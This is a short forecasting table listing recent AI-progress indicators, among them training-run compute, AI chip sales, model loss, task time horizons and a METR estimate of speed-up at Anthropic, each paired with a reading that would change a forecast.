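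| Quantity | Recent value | Reading that should change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (July 2025) | Under 3 × 10²⁷ at the end of 2027: assume about twofold growth a year instead of fivefold |
| AI chips sold each quarter, by computing power | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Under 1.5-fold over four quarters: lower all forecasts of compute beyond the next two years |
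| Loss of OpenAI's best model on the same code | 0.732 (November 2026) | Still above 0.70 at the end of 2027: treat the fall of 2026 as catching up |
| Time horizon on tasks that people have actually completed | Growing about 10-fold a year | Under threefold over a year, across several models: use a doubling time of seven months or more |
| Benchmark horizon divided by horizon on real company work | 33 at OpenAI, 41 at Google | Above 100: stop using benchmark hours to forecast research work |
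| METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic | 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Whole range above 2: forecast a rising growth rate instead of a straight line |
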